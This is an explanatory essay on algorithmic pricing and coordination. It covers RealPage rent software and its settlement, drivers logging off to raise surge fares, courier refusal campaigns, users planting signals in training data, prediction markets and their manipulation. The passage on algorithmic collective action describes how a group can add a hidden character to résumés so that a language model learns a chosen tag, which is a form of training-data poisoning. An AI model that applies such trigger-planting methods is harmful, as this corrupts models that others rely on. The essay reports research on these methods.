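| $70 (Council of Economic Advisers) | YieldStar and AIRM users with each other, and LRO users with each other | Averages for metropolitan areas, 2023 |

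The Council's figure is the highest, and most of the difference probably comes from its method. The Council had no data on individual buildings, so it approximated tenants' sensitivity to rent from software usage in each metropolitan area. It also assumed that landlords coordinated, based on an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's study, and didn't test this itself. The rise in rents by 2023 explains only part of the gap, because $70 was 4% of the average rent, while $25 was less than 2% of the average rent in Calder-Wang and Kim's sample. A larger coordinating group doesn't explain the gap, because the Council treated the two programs separately.

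All three figures leave out landlords who don't use the software. Those landlords can charge more when their competitors do, so the total cost to renters may be higher.

### What the test leaves open

Calder-Wang and Kim describe their results in their slides as "not forensic evidence of collusion or price fixing". They use "coordination" to mean only that the rents are better explained by landlords maximizing their joint profit than by each maximizing its own. They had no access to the pricing programs, so they can't tell how this pattern came about or whether it was legal.

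Coordinated rents could have several causes, which would put the goal in very different places. A programmer may have written joint profit into the code, which would make it the coordinator's objective and presumably the owner's. Or the management companies' own algorithms may have learned to avoid undercutting one another, in which case we should look for the goal among the participants.

The software could also have wrongly estimated how tenants react to rent. Suppose it tests higher rents in both buildings on the street at the same time. Each building then loses 10 tenants for every extra $100, because tenants gain nothing by moving across the street. If the software treats this as the effect of one building's own rent, it will recommend $500 to each landlord, calculating that this maximises that landlord's own profit. Joint profit would then be an emergent objective, produced by a flaw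 in the experiment.

An investigator with access to the program could tell deliberate joint pricing from this kind of mistake. Suppose one of the landlords drops the software and keeps charging $500. A program that maximizes its customers' joint profit would no longer count the former customer's profit, so it should cut its recommendation for the other building to $375. A program with the wrong estimate would keep recommending $500 until new data corrected it.

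It isn't clear that a software company would want to recommend rents that maximize landlords' joint profits. Calder-Wang and Kim cite the economist Joseph Harrington, who argues that a provider should recommend competitive prices because inflated ones could put off new customers. They reply that coordinated prices would rise as more landlords joined, which could help the provider show existing customers that the software was worth paying for. They suggest that if a conduct test found evidence of coordination on this or another platform, the result could help justify a closer investigation with access to the code.

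### Shared information without collusion

Landlords who know more about the market may charge different rents even if they still compete. Suppose demand on the street varies, so that the 10 in the formula is 5 in a bad year and 15 in a good one. Landlords who can't tell which kind of year it is charge $333 in both. If pooled data lets them tell, they charge $167 in a bad year and $500 in a good one, although each still cares only about their own profit. More tenants rent in good years, so the average rent per tenant rises from $333 to $417.

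Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, try to separate this information effect from a collusion effect. This is hard because nobody knows what each landlord knew. The ordinary conduct test compares rents with actual demand, as if landlords had known it in advance. The newer method uses Bayes correlated equilibrium, which covers every outcome that competing firms could reach, whatever information they had. In each such outcome, it is as if a mediator privately recommended a price to each firm, and no firm could expect to do better by charging a different one.

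The method finds all the costs that would make the observed rents consistent with this kind of competition. If none of those costs are plausible, better information can't explain the rents, and landlords must have had some other reason not to undercut one another, such as fear of retaliation. A fixed recommendation of $500 on the street in an average year would fail this test if landlords knew their demand, because each could earn more by charging $375.

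In their preliminary draft, Calder-Wang and colleagues use the term "gray zone" for the range that better information could explain. They don't quantify how much of the rent increase falls into it, so pooled information could account for some or even all of the increase.

The results for LRO give reason to doubt that pooling data explains everything. LRO users typed in their own data instead of drawing on RealPage's pool of confidential leases, yet the conduct test favoured joint profit for them almost as strongly as for YieldStar users. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the Justice Department notes that some of the typed-in data was confidential information about competitors.

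### Full buildings

Doane, Froeb and colleagues argue in *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case* that landlords have little to gain from coordinating. In February 2026, the average occupancy of American apartments was 94.3%. When a landlord raises the rent and the building across the street is nearly full, few tenants can move there, so competition between landlords does little to hold rents down.

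Suppose each building in the example has only 50 flats. At $333 there would be more applicants than flats, so both landlords would raise their rents until demand matched the number of flats at $500. That rent also maximizes their combined profit, so they could not earn more together by agreeing on rents.

Doane and colleagues put Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate at roughly 1.5% of rent. In Germany, pricing algorithms raised petrol stations' margins by about 28% where two competing stations both used them. Landlords' limited space could well explain much of this difference, since a petrol station can serve extra customers whenever a rival raises its price. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, though, because a margin is only part of a price.

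This argument is about the size of the gain and leaves open whether landlords priced jointly. Calder-Wang and Kim also partly accounted for nearly full buildings by assuming that costs rise steeply as a building fills. Even 1.5% adds up to a large sum across 4.2 million units.

Doane and colleagues argue that the software may even lower rents. Landlords who know how full their rivals' buildings are can cut rents whenever the rivals have empty flats, and the rivals will cut theirs too. Better forecasts also give landlords less reason to keep a flat empty in the hope of a tenant who will pay more. Both effects should lead to lower rents and fuller buildings. Calder-Wang and Kim found this pattern in the recession, but during the recovery the software's users had higher rents and more vacancies than other landlords. Doane and colleagues disclose that two of their article's four authors, Luke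 Froeb and Steven Tschantz, have worked as consultants on algorithmic price-fixing cases.

### The federal settlement

The Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024, two years after an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica. On 24 November 2025, the department and the company announced a settlement, which set these main limits:

- When the software recommends a rent, it may generally use only the landlord's own confidential data and public information. A building with too little history may borrow data from a building in another metropolitan area, and RealPage may make limited use of market surveys from before 30 September 2024.
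- RealPage may train its models on confidential data only if the data is at least 12 months old and doesn't come from active leases. The existing models may not distinguish areas smaller than a state, and future models trained on such data may not distinguish areas within the country at all.
- RealPage may not obstruct landlords who want to override a recommendation. Landlords must set their own conditions for automatic acceptance, and any cap on rent changes must be the same for increases and decreases.
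- The company may not conduct new market surveys for this software or discuss pricing strategies with landlords at its user meetings.

A monitor will check compliance with the settlement for three years, and the department can extend the monitoring by up to 18 months. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and paid no penalty. According to ProPublica, the company said the settlement formalised changes it had "already made or planned", and its lawyer said RealPage's use of data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies.

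The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a nonprofit that favours stronger competition enforcement, was the settlement's most detailed critic. It argues that rent-pricing software can coordinate landlords by pooling their data and by giving them common pricing rules, and that the settlement does too little about either.

The Institute objects that RealPage may still use information about competitors that a landlord types in. In a city with a few large landlords, one of them could collect the others' plans and enter them all. The Justice Department says that its ban on sharing covers such data, but the Institute wants to know how much of it the software may still use when it recommends rents. The Institute also says that the definition of a competing property could be read to cover only landlords who don't use RealPage's pricing software. Under that reading, the company could keep using all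 its customers' current data to set one another's rents. The Institute considers this the less natural reading, but expects RealPage to prefer whichever reading suits it best.

The problem of competing landlords following common rules is harder to fix with limits on data. For example, RealPage could recommend a 20% increase to every landlord in a city. Landlords who guessed that their competitors had received the same advice could safely raise rents by 10%, without anyone using confidential data. Software that tests higher rents everywhere at once can also overestimate how much a landlord can charge for one building, and it could make the same mistake with year-old data.

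The Institute asked for a monitor with the necessary expertise. It also asked the department to track rents in the affected cities, so that the department could reopen the case if rents stayed above the competitive level. Economists could also repeat the conduct test with data from after the settlement. If pooled data caused landlords to price jointly, the assumption that they maximize joint profit should no longer explain their rents better than the assumption that each maximizes its own.

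Other critics think there was little to fix. In *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, the law firm Taft called the federal case "much ado about nothing" and told landlords they could mostly carry on as before. Doane and colleagues fear the settlement will do harm, because it bars the detailed, current data that they think would make landlords compete harder.

The Justice Department considered eight comments and stood by the settlement in its *Response to Public Comments* (2026). A federal judge in North Carolina approved it in May (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026). The government's cases against landlords continued, with a final judgment for the landlord LivCor and a proposed settlement with Willow Bridge in July. A group of states told the court that the federal deal didn't resolve their own claims against RealPage, according to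 Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

Renters had separately sued RealPage and about 50 large landlords. In October 2026, a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements of nearly $360 million in that litigation (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). Neither the renters' settlements nor the federal government's settlement with RealPage required a court to decide whether the software had raised anyone's rent.

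## Drivers and users who act together against the algorithm

Ride-hailing drivers at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, coordinated on purpose, whereas RealPage's customers may have priced jointly without ever agreeing to do so. *Price Cycles in Ridesharing Platforms* (Yu, Ma and Wierman, 2022) quotes a news report that several times a night the drivers all switched off their Uber and Lyft apps for a minute or two. The software detected a shortage of drivers and raised the fare, and the drivers switched their apps back on to collect it. They were pursuing their own goal through a system that the companies had built for other purposes.

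### When it pays to log off

An Uber fare combines a base cost, which depends on the trip's distance and duration, with a surge fee, which rises when customers outnumber available drivers. The surge fee is meant to attract more drivers and persuade some customers to wait.

Schröder, Storch and colleagues (2020), in *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility*, model the drivers' choice as a game between two drivers who compete for an average of *D* customers, where *D* lies between 1 and 2. If *S* drivers are online and *S* is less than *D*, the fare is

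base cost + maximum surge fee × (*D* − *S*)/*D*.

If both drivers stay online, the fare is the base cost and they share the customers. If one logs off, the fare rises a little and the driver who stayed online is sure of a customer. The other logs back on and gets a customer with probability *D* − 1. If both log off, the fare rises to its maximum, and they share the customers at that fare as long as they accept before the software reacts.

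With a base cost of $10 and a maximum surge fee of $5, a driver's expected earnings are:

| Customers (*D*) | Both online | Online while the other is off | Off while the other is online | Both off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | $6.00 | $10.83 | $2.17 | $9.00 |
| 1.6 | $8.00 | $11.88 | $7.13 | $12.00 |
| 1.8 | $9.00 | $12.22 | $9.78 | $13.50 |

With 1.2 customers, each driver earns more by staying online, whatever the other does. Both therefore stay online, although each would earn $3 more if both logged off (a prisoner's dilemma). With 1.8 customers, each driver earns more by logging off, whatever the other does, so they don't need an agreement.

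With 1.6 customers, each driver does best to copy the other, so there is one equilibrium with both online and another with both offline. The game's potential is higher when both are online, even though both earn more when they are offline. A message could be enough to move the drivers to the offline equilibrium, as with the two riders choosing between the station and the harbour. Yu and colleagues quote a driver at Los Angeles airport who wanted people to take turns holding up a sign at the entrance, telling drivers to stay logged off until fares reached 2.5 times the normal level.

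Log-offs are riskier when customers are sensitive to price, because a higher fare puts some of them off and may leave a driver with nobody to pick up. In the example, a $2 cap on the surge fee would make staying online the only equilibrium in all three rows. But Schröder and colleagues doubt that caps work in practice and warn that they can backfire if customers are very sensitive to price. They suggest shared rides or better public transport instead.

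### Price data from 59 urban areas

Outsiders usually can't see how many drivers are online, so Schröder and colleagues checked prices for signs that drivers were logging off. In May and June 2019, they collected about 28 million Uber price estimates for 137 routes in 59 urban areas on six continents. At Reagan airport, the surge fee jumped repeatedly during the evening while the base cost stayed flat. The jumps didn't match the number of seats on arriving planes, which suggests sudden demand wasn't causing them.

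They then separated each route's price changes into slow ones, which mostly reflect traffic, and fast ones, which reflect the surge fee. Six other locations had fast changes as large and frequent as those at Reagan: two in New York and one each in Chicago, Montreal, Warsaw and Chennai. Brussels had no significant surges, and San Francisco's were large but rare.

Schröder and colleagues consider deliberate log-offs a likely explanation for the pattern in these six places, but acknowledge that the prices don't prove it. Pricing software can also cause swings without any strategy by the drivers. Yu and colleagues mention research by Freund and van Ryzin in which the supply of drivers rises and falls because the software switches between only two prices. The evidence for deliberate log-offs is stronger at Reagan airport because there are also reports of what the drivers did.

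### Price cycles that cost drivers money

Drivers who log off together don't necessarily earn more. Yu and colleagues model a city neighbourhood where drivers and riders arrive at steady rates. The more drivers are waiting, the closer the nearest one is to a new rider. The platform gradually changes prices to reach the steady state with the highest social welfare, meaning the value of the trips to riders minus everyone's waiting costs.

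The drivers in the model go offline when the price falls below one threshold and come back when it rises above another. While they are offline, the price climbs and more drivers arrive in the area. When they all come back at once, the price drops until they go offline again.

Yu and colleagues prove that such a cycle can be a Nash equilibrium, so no driver gains by being the only one to leave it. But if the market is dense enough, every stable cycle gives drivers a lower total payoff than the platform's steady state would. Some drivers catch the high prices, but many are paid less than the steady price, and their total waiting costs are higher. Riders as a group may benefit, because those who get a ride can pay less on average, although the service becomes unreliable.

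The platform can prevent stable cycles by setting a minimum price, because drivers have less reason to leave if the price can't fall very far. As a rule of thumb, the minimum should be the price at which twice as many riders would request a trip as in the steady state. If 100 riders an hour request trips at a steady price of $12 and 200 would request them at $8, the minimum is $8. This result assumes that the platform aims to maximise welfare and has good information about the market. A platform that aimed mainly to increase its own revenue might choose a different minimum or none.

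### Refusing low-paying deliveries

Couriers can also put pressure on a platform while they stay online. According to Yu and colleagues, many drivers for the American delivery company DoorDash refused any order that paid less than $7. This campaign, #DeclineNow, relied on the platform's rule of offering a declined order to other available drivers for slightly more money (Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Decline Now*, 2024). A refusal helps to raise pay overall, but the driver who refuses may end up without an order.

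Suppose an order starts at $4 and each refusal adds 25 cents. It then takes 12 refusals in a row to reach $7. If 90% of the drivers who receive the offer support the campaign, the chance of 12 straight refusals is 0.9¹², or 28%. With 99% support, it is 89%. A few drivers who accept any offer can therefore keep pay down for everyone.

Sigg and colleagues find in their model that collective refusal works less well when there are more surplus drivers. They suggest that drivers organise in shifts so that fewer compete for the same orders.

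BNN Bloomberg (2021) reported that the campaign's online forum had 40,000 people and that members said they had already raised pay in several parts of the country, including Pennsylvania's Lehigh Valley. There was no reliable way to quantify the effect.

These drivers share a goal, though they aren't a group agent in List's sense. They agreed on a threshold, and each gave up orders in the hope that pay would rise for all. Users whose opinions drift in the same direction because of the feed a platform's owner gives them don't share a goal.

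A platform's design can influence whether couriers organise and form a goal of their own. In *Delivering Solidarity*, the sociologist Ya-Wen Lei (2021) compared Chinese food couriers who worked under managers at local delivery stations with gig couriers who logged on when they chose. Although the gig couriers worked in greater isolation, they were more likely to see their work as exploitative and to protest together. Lei argues that the gig platforms' technology, contracts and management fed grievances and left room for couriers to mobilise, while the station system limited both grievances and mobilisation.

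### Planting a signal in the data

Users of a platform that learns from their data can try to change what it learns. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) developed a theory of this in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*. Algorithmic collective action covers any case in which participants jointly change their behaviour or data to change what an algorithm does.

Suppose freelancers want a job platform's software to tag their résumés with a well-paid skill. They agree on a signal, such as an unusual character that readers won't notice, and add it to their résumés together with the tag. If a share α of all users takes part, the software learns from the mixture

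*P* = α*P*\* + (1 − α)*P*₀,

where *P*\* describes the altered résumés and *P*₀ the ordinary ones. The collective's success, *S*(α), is the probability that a random résumé with the signal added gets the desired tag from the trained software. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the main result in a simple form:

*S*(α) ≥ 1 − ξ(1 − α)/α,

where ξ is the share of ordinary résumés that already contain the signal.

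Accurate software gives each kind of résumé its most common tag. So among résumés with the signal, the collective can lose only on the kinds where ordinary résumés outnumber its own, and there are few of these if the signal is rare.

If a platform has a million résumés and a signal occurs naturally in one out of 10,000, a collective of 1,000 people has α = 0.001, so its success is at least 1 − 0.0001 × 999, or 90%. With only 100 people, the guaranteed minimum is close to zero. If the signal occurred naturally in 1% of résumés, the collective would need about 91,000 people to guarantee the same 90%.

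This version of the formula assumes that the software fits its data perfectly. The guarantee is weaker for less accurate software, and Hardt and colleagues corrected this part of their analysis in 2024.

They also tested the theory on almost 30,000 real résumés from a platform for freelancers, training a language model more than 2,000 times to recognise ten IT skills. When members could change both their résumés and the tags, altering fewer than 100 résumés was enough for nearly perfect success. When they could change only the text, it took a few hundred. Better-trained models were easier to influence, because the collective relies on the model learning the patterns in its data. The firm's objective doesn't change, but training the model to meet it also advances the collective's goal.

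A tag is worth having only if it affects what people earn. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner show that if being promoted by the software adds β to a person's income, members gain on average at least β times the collective's success rate, *S*(α). If promotion is worth $100 a month and the collective succeeds 90% of the time, members gain an average of at least $90 a month each. Users can therefore gain more by manipulating a platform's predictions when those predictions have a larger effect on income.

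A collective's absolute size matters as well as its share of a platform's users. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) points out that members can pool their data to estimate which strategy works best, and that larger groups get better estimates. A 0.1% share is 10 people on a platform with 10,000 users but 1,000 on one with a million, so large platforms may be more vulnerable.

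### Fans, playlists and niche books

Some collectives can succeed without doing the platform much harm. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, simulated fans who want a streaming service to recommend a new song. Each fan could add the song to one playlist but change nothing else. The researchers used a recommendation model that the streaming company Deezer had deployed, and trained it on 980,000 Spotify playlists.

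The song's position was crucial, and the best position depended on the size of the group. Small groups did best by placing it right after the least popular song in each playlist. The model has few examples of what follows an obscure song, so even one new example can make a difference. Larger groups did better by placing it just before popular songs.

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner measure amplification, which is the share of playlists for which the model recommends the song, divided by the share of playlists that the fans changed. By changing 0.025% of the playlists, or about 245, the fans achieved an amplification of up to 25. At that level, the model recommended the song for about one playlist in 160, which is 40 times as often as an average song that appears equally often in the training data. Groups that always put the song in the same position achieved almost no amplification.

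The fans need only rough information about which songs are unpopular. A group with 1% of the playlists achieved more than 85% of the possible amplification by using current stream counts from Spotify's website, even though the playlists were at least seven years old.

The fans did little harm to the platform. Even when they controlled more than 3% of the playlists, fewer than 15% of the recommendations for their song displaced a song that the listener would have wanted. The displaced songs came from artists of all levels of popularity. But if fans of an already famous artist used the same method, they could make the industry more unequal. The experiment also doesn't account for how a real company might respond.

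Users may even benefit a platform when they mean to protest it. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, study campaigns in which people deliberately interact with content they believe an algorithm suppresses. In their model, the recommender simplifies its data on users' tastes and loses the preferences of a small group. Mainstream users can correct this by rating a niche item as if they liked it more than they do. They have to exaggerate enough to affect the recommender, but not so much that it classifies them as members of the niche group.

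Under these conditions, the small group gets better recommendations and nobody gets worse ones. The platform also gains, whether its goal is accurate recommendations or more engagement. In a survey by Fedorova and colleagues, 32 of 100 users said they had interacted with or avoided content to influence other people's feeds.

### Mistakes and rival groups

Real groups don't follow instructions perfectly. In *Sync or Sink*, Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) repeated the résumé experiment with members who made mistakes. Members were told to insert a certain character every 20 words, but some used the wrong character and the wrong tag. For a collective with 0.5% of the résumés, many such mistakes reduced success from nearly 100% to below 60%.

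A smaller, more careful group can do better than a larger one. In one comparison, a collective with 0.25% of the résumés and a 10% error rate beat one with 0.5% and a 40% error rate. The training data contained 20,000 résumés, so the smaller group had about 45 correct résumés and the larger group had about 60. The larger group did worse despite having more correct résumés, which suggests that the incorrect ones did active harm.

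Other groups can interfere as well. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) extends the theory to several groups, each with its own signal and with target labels that may overlap. Karan and colleagues calculate how much a rival can reduce a collective's guaranteed success. For perfectly accurate software and the worst case, in which everyone else's data points clearly to a different label, their formula becomes

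*S*(α₁) ≥ 1 − (α₂/α₁) × *o* − ξ(1 − α₁ − α₂)/α₁,

where α₁ and α₂ are the sizes of the collective and its rival, and *o* is the share of the rival's data that contains the collective's signal.

Suppose a second group of 1,000 joins the million-résumé platform and wants a different tag. If a quarter of its résumés contain the first group's signal, the first group's guaranteed success falls from 90% to 65%. If all of them contain it, the first group has no guarantee. An earlier simulation study, *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), found that two groups with the same signal and different targets greatly reduced each other's success. Groups that used different characters could also interfere with each other this way, perhaps because the software treated the characters as similar.

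The software may then give neither group what it wanted, and the firm still ends up with a model that learned from distorted data.

### Drivers who can read the platform's rules

The drivers at Reagan airport had to work out how the software sets fares. An EU directive that member states must write into national law by December 2026 will require platforms to tell workers the main parameters of automated decisions. *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* (Wang and Fielbaum, 2026) simulated how drivers might use this information. All 500 drivers in its model of Manhattan were language models instructed to maximise their own net income.

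The simulated platform offers to pay idle drivers to move to areas where it needs them. Under a reactive policy, these are areas where it has just lost customers, while under an anticipatory policy, they are areas where it forecasts that the extra commission will exceed the cost. Drivers who didn't know the rules declined about 80% of these offers, compared with about 25% for drivers who knew them.

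Disclosure reduced the platform's profit by 3.7% under the reactive policy and left it about the same under the anticipatory one. Without disclosure, many drivers had turned down the reactive policy's payment to relocate and then gone to the suggested area anyway, but once they knew the rules, they accepted the payment. Drivers' average income still fell by $2.80 a day, partly because fares fell slightly.

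In another version, 100 drivers used a language model and the other 400 always obeyed the platform. With the rules hidden, the first group earned $20.80 a day more under the reactive policy than if everyone had obeyed, while the obedient drivers lost $4.50 each. Under the anticipatory policy, the first group gained $87.10 and the obedient drivers gained $2.00, because the platform served more customers. The platform's policy therefore partly determines whether drivers who look after themselves hurt other drivers.

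These results may not carry over to people, because Wang and Fielbaum meant their simulated drivers to represent AI assistants that real drivers might use, not to imitate human behaviour. The results also depend on the language model. In a smaller test with ten drivers, disclosure under the reactive policy lowered the platform's profit with one model and raised it with another. The simulated drivers also couldn't log off, so the study can't show whether disclosure would make coordinated log-offs more common.

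### Two optimisers in one system

When participants organise, at least two optimisers shape the outcome. In Yu and colleagues' dense market, the platform wants reliable service and the drivers want better pay, but the result is unreliable service and lower pay. An observer who inferred a goal from the price curve alone might conclude that someone wanted prices to swing.

Changing the rules would help to correct this mistake. If a minimum price ended the swings and the drivers stayed online, the swings would have been only a by-product of their attempt to earn more. If the drivers found another way to create a shortage, such as accepting trips and then cancelling them, that would suggest they were still pursuing higher fares together. In neither case would the swings be an emergent objective, because no one, and nothing in the system as a whole, would be working to restore them.

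A second optimiser can be harder to notice when it works through data. Someone who read the streaming service's code would find software that predicts which songs follow one another, and no mention of the song the fans were promoting. The fans' goal would show up only in the playlists, or in a comparison between a model trained on the altered playlists and one trained on the originals.

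## Prediction markets and decision markets

The fans who edited their playlists wanted to change a program's prediction. Traders in a prediction market also change a prediction, but on average they make money only if they improve it. Most of them care about the money and not the event, yet their combined bets produce an estimate that can be better than almost any trader's own.

### How bets become a probability

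The usual contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the event has a 70% chance expects the contract to pay 70 cents on average, so they buy when it costs less and sell when it costs more. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it. When nobody wants to trade any further, people read a price of 62 cents as a 62% probability.

On exchanges such as Polymarket and Kalshi, each buyer needs a seller. Both have many buyers and sellers. Their combined monthly volume rose from under $5 billion in September 2025 to about $24 billion in April 2026, according to *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026). But a question that interests only a dozen people may attract no trades. The economist Robin Hanson designed a market maker for such cases, a program that always offers to trade at a price it calculates with a formula.

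The formula comes from scoring rules, which pay a forecaster according to the probability they gave to what actually happened. Under the logarithmic rule, the payment is *b* ln *r* plus a constant, where *r* is that probability and *b* is a number the sponsor chooses. Forecasters expect to earn the most by reporting what they believe. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, lets anyone replace the current forecast with their own. That person receives the score of the new forecast and pays the score of the old one, which comes to

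*b* ln(new probability / old probability),

where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred.

The same rule can run as a shop that sells $1 contracts. Brown and McCormick (2026), in *Carroll Mechanisms*, give the formulas. If the shop has sold *y* contracts on "yes" and *n* on "no", it calculates

*C* = *b* ln(e^(*y*/*b*) + e^(*n*/*b*)).

A purchase costs whatever it adds to *C*, and the current price of "yes" is e^(*y*/*b*) / (e^(*y*/*b*) + e^(*n*/*b*)).

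Suppose *b* is 100 and the shop has sold nothing yet, so the price is 0.5. A trader who believes the chance is 0.8 buys until the price reaches 0.8. This takes 100 ln 4, or 138.6 contracts, and costs 100 ln 5 − 100 ln 2, or $91.60. If the event happens, the trader collects $138.60, for a profit of $47.00. If it doesn't, the trader loses the $91.60. If 0.8 is the right probability, the expected gain is 0.8 × 47.0 − 0.2 × 91.6, or $19.30. Stopping at 0.7 would bring an expected $16.70, and continuing to 0.9 would bring only $14.80, so the trader does best by moving the price to the probability they believe.

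A second trader who believes the probability is 0.6 would then move the price down to 0.6. If the event happens, the first trader gains $47.00, the second loses $28.80, and the sponsor pays the difference of $18.20. The sponsor would have paid the same amount to one person who moved the price from 0.5 to 0.6. The sponsor's total payment depends only on the first and last prices, however many people trade. In this example it can't exceed 100 ln 2, or $69.30.

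Under Hanson's logarithmic rule, a conditional bet on rain on Tuesday if it rains on Monday doesn't change the estimated chance of rain on Monday. Hanson proved that no other market scoring rule has this property when there are three or more outcomes.

### A market that learns when its traders don't

A market can also learn over time, even if no trader changes their mind. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) studies traders who follow the Kelly rule, staking the share of their wealth that makes it grow fastest in the long run. A trader who thinks the probability of "yes" is *p*, when the price *m* is lower, stakes (*p* − *m*)/(1 − *m*) of their wealth on "yes". If all traders do this and take the price as given, the price at which supply meets demand is the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth.

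For example, two traders start with $1,000 each. The optimist always gives the event a probability of 0.8, and the pessimist always gives it 0.4. The price is 0.6. The optimist stakes $500 on "yes" and the pessimist $333 on "no". If the event happens, the optimist ends up with $1,333 and the pessimist with $667. In the next round, the optimist's belief counts twice as much as the pessimist's, so the price rises to 0.67.

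Bayes' rule gives the same numbers for an observer who starts out thinking the two traders are equally likely to be right. After seeing the event happen, the observer would put the probability that the optimist is right at 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or two-thirds, which is the optimist's new share of the money. Each trader's share acts as a prior probability, which the payouts update. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that this match with Bayes' rule holds for any number of traders.

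They also prove a limit on the market's loss that holds without any assumption about how the world works. They measure a forecaster's loss as the sum, over all rounds, of ln(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The market's total loss can exceed that of any one trader by at most ln(1/*w*), where *w* is the share of the money that the trader started with. With 100 equally rich traders, the market's total loss exceeds the best trader's by at most 4.6, however many rounds there are.

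In one simulation, 100 traders with fixed, randomly chosen beliefs about an event's probability bet on it 150 times. The true probability was 0.5. The price closely followed the share of rounds so far in which the event had happened. After 15 rounds, the event had happened ten times, and the richest traders were those who believed its probability was about two-thirds. When traders staked only a fifth of the amount the Kelly criterion recommends, the price remained more volatile and depended more on recent rounds.

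Real traders don't all follow the Kelly rule, and they learn from prices, which this model mostly leaves out. Still, the result shows that a group can update rationally even when none of its members update.

### A belief without a goal

A price that behaves like this resembles a belief. It gives a probability, changes with new evidence, and can differ from every trader's own estimate. But List's definition of an agent also requires goals and the ability to act on them. Suppose traders bet on whether the courier platform's average wait will stay under 20 minutes this winter. If the city closes a bridge, the price drops, but nothing in the market sends out more riders. By the adaptation test, short waits are therefore not the market's goal.

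Accuracy is a better candidate for the market's goal, because money flows to traders whose forecasts come true. Treating the market as if it aimed at accuracy predicts how prices develop, even though each trader cares only about their own wealth. The critic's only goal in the actor-critic program is likewise to predict well. A prediction market is a critic without an actor, and it gains a goal beyond accuracy only when someone ties the price to an action.

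This tie can form without anyone planning it. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) argues that market prices can help coordinate people as well as reflect what they expect. A donor who sees a candidate's price fall may give to someone else, which makes the price another case of performative prediction. Newspapers and television channels now quote these prices next to polls, so many people who never trade can react to them. As long as they each react in their own way, the price influences events without pushing them in any particular direction.

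### Who set Kalshi's prices in 2024

In the 2024 American election, prediction markets gave Donald Trump better odds than the leading poll-based models did. Critics attributed this to the traders, whom they believed to be young men who liked Trump. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, tested this explanation with anonymous trading records that Kalshi supplied. The records cover $338 million in purchases during the month before the election.

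The critics were right about age and sex, since 86% of the traders were male and half were under 30. Judging by where the traders lived, the critics appear to have been wrong about politics. Most of the money came from areas that voted only 28% Republican, and people who traded just once put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris. Traders with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and the side they took was unrelated to how their neighbours voted. The price therefore mostly reflected a minority of frequent traders, roughly as one would expect if bets count in proportion to money.

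Crane and Strumpf measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), averaged over days. Lower scores are better.

| Forecaster | National race | Seven battleground states | 19 Senate races | 24 House districts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | 0.185 | 0.182 | 0.090 | 0.241 |
| Polymarket | 0.166 | 0.167 | 0.090 | – |
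| Silver Bulletin | 0.241 | – | – | – |
| The Economist | 0.252 | 0.213 | 0.108 | – |
| FiveThirtyEight | 0.252 | 0.230 | 0.094 | 0.192 |

The national result is less impressive than the gap suggests. A forecaster who gave Trump a 57% chance every day would have scored 0.185, and one who gave him 50% would have scored 0.250, but a single election can't show which of them had judged the chances better. The battleground states add little, since Trump won all seven. The Senate races are a fairer test, and Kalshi did only slightly better than FiveThirtyEight in them. FiveThirtyEight did clearly better in the House districts, where Kalshi's contracts ran for six days and drew just $236,000.

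PredictIt, an exchange that limits each trader to $850 per contract, offers some evidence that money matters more than who the traders are. It scored 0.219 in the national race, worse than all the markets without such a cap. In 2016, registered Democrats on PredictIt had put 36% of their shares on Trump, and registered Republicans had put 58%. A cap keeps traders with good forecasts from gaining as much weight in the market as Kelly bettors would, so other traders' party loyalties count for more.

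### How long a false price lasts

A rich trader can move a market's price if the price weights traders' beliefs by their money. If a Kelly bettor with 20% of the money bets as though the chance of an event were 0.9, while everyone else believes it is 0.5, the price becomes 0.58. In *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026) found that a big trader with a biased view shifted the price of a simulated election market in proportion to their share of the capital. The shift lasted longer when other traders followed the price or were slow to learn.

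A manipulator who makes bad bets loses money, and therefore influence over the market, but only when the contracts pay out. In a market with hundreds of short rounds, this happens quickly. A market on a presidential election pays out only once, too late to prevent any effects of the manipulated price.

*Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reports that experimenters placed random trades on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, and could still see the effect on prices weeks later, especially in markets with few traders. These results cast doubt on researchers' long-held belief that other traders would soon correct a manipulated price.

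In *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) estimated what it might cost to get a false price into the news. They matched 173.7 million Polymarket trades from 2024 and 2025 with press sentences that quoted odds. They picked out about 45,000 price moves of at least five percentage points in which heavy trading went mostly one way. In the days after such a move, journalists cited the market about 33% more often than usual.

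The same news might have caused both the trading and the citations, so this doesn't show that anyone can buy coverage. Dividing the money behind a typical five-point move by the chance of a citation gives $0.7 million to $1 million per citation. The figure is about the same for obscure and famous markets, because obscure ones are cheaper to move but journalists rarely quote them. Few traders would pay that much, but a campaign or a government might.

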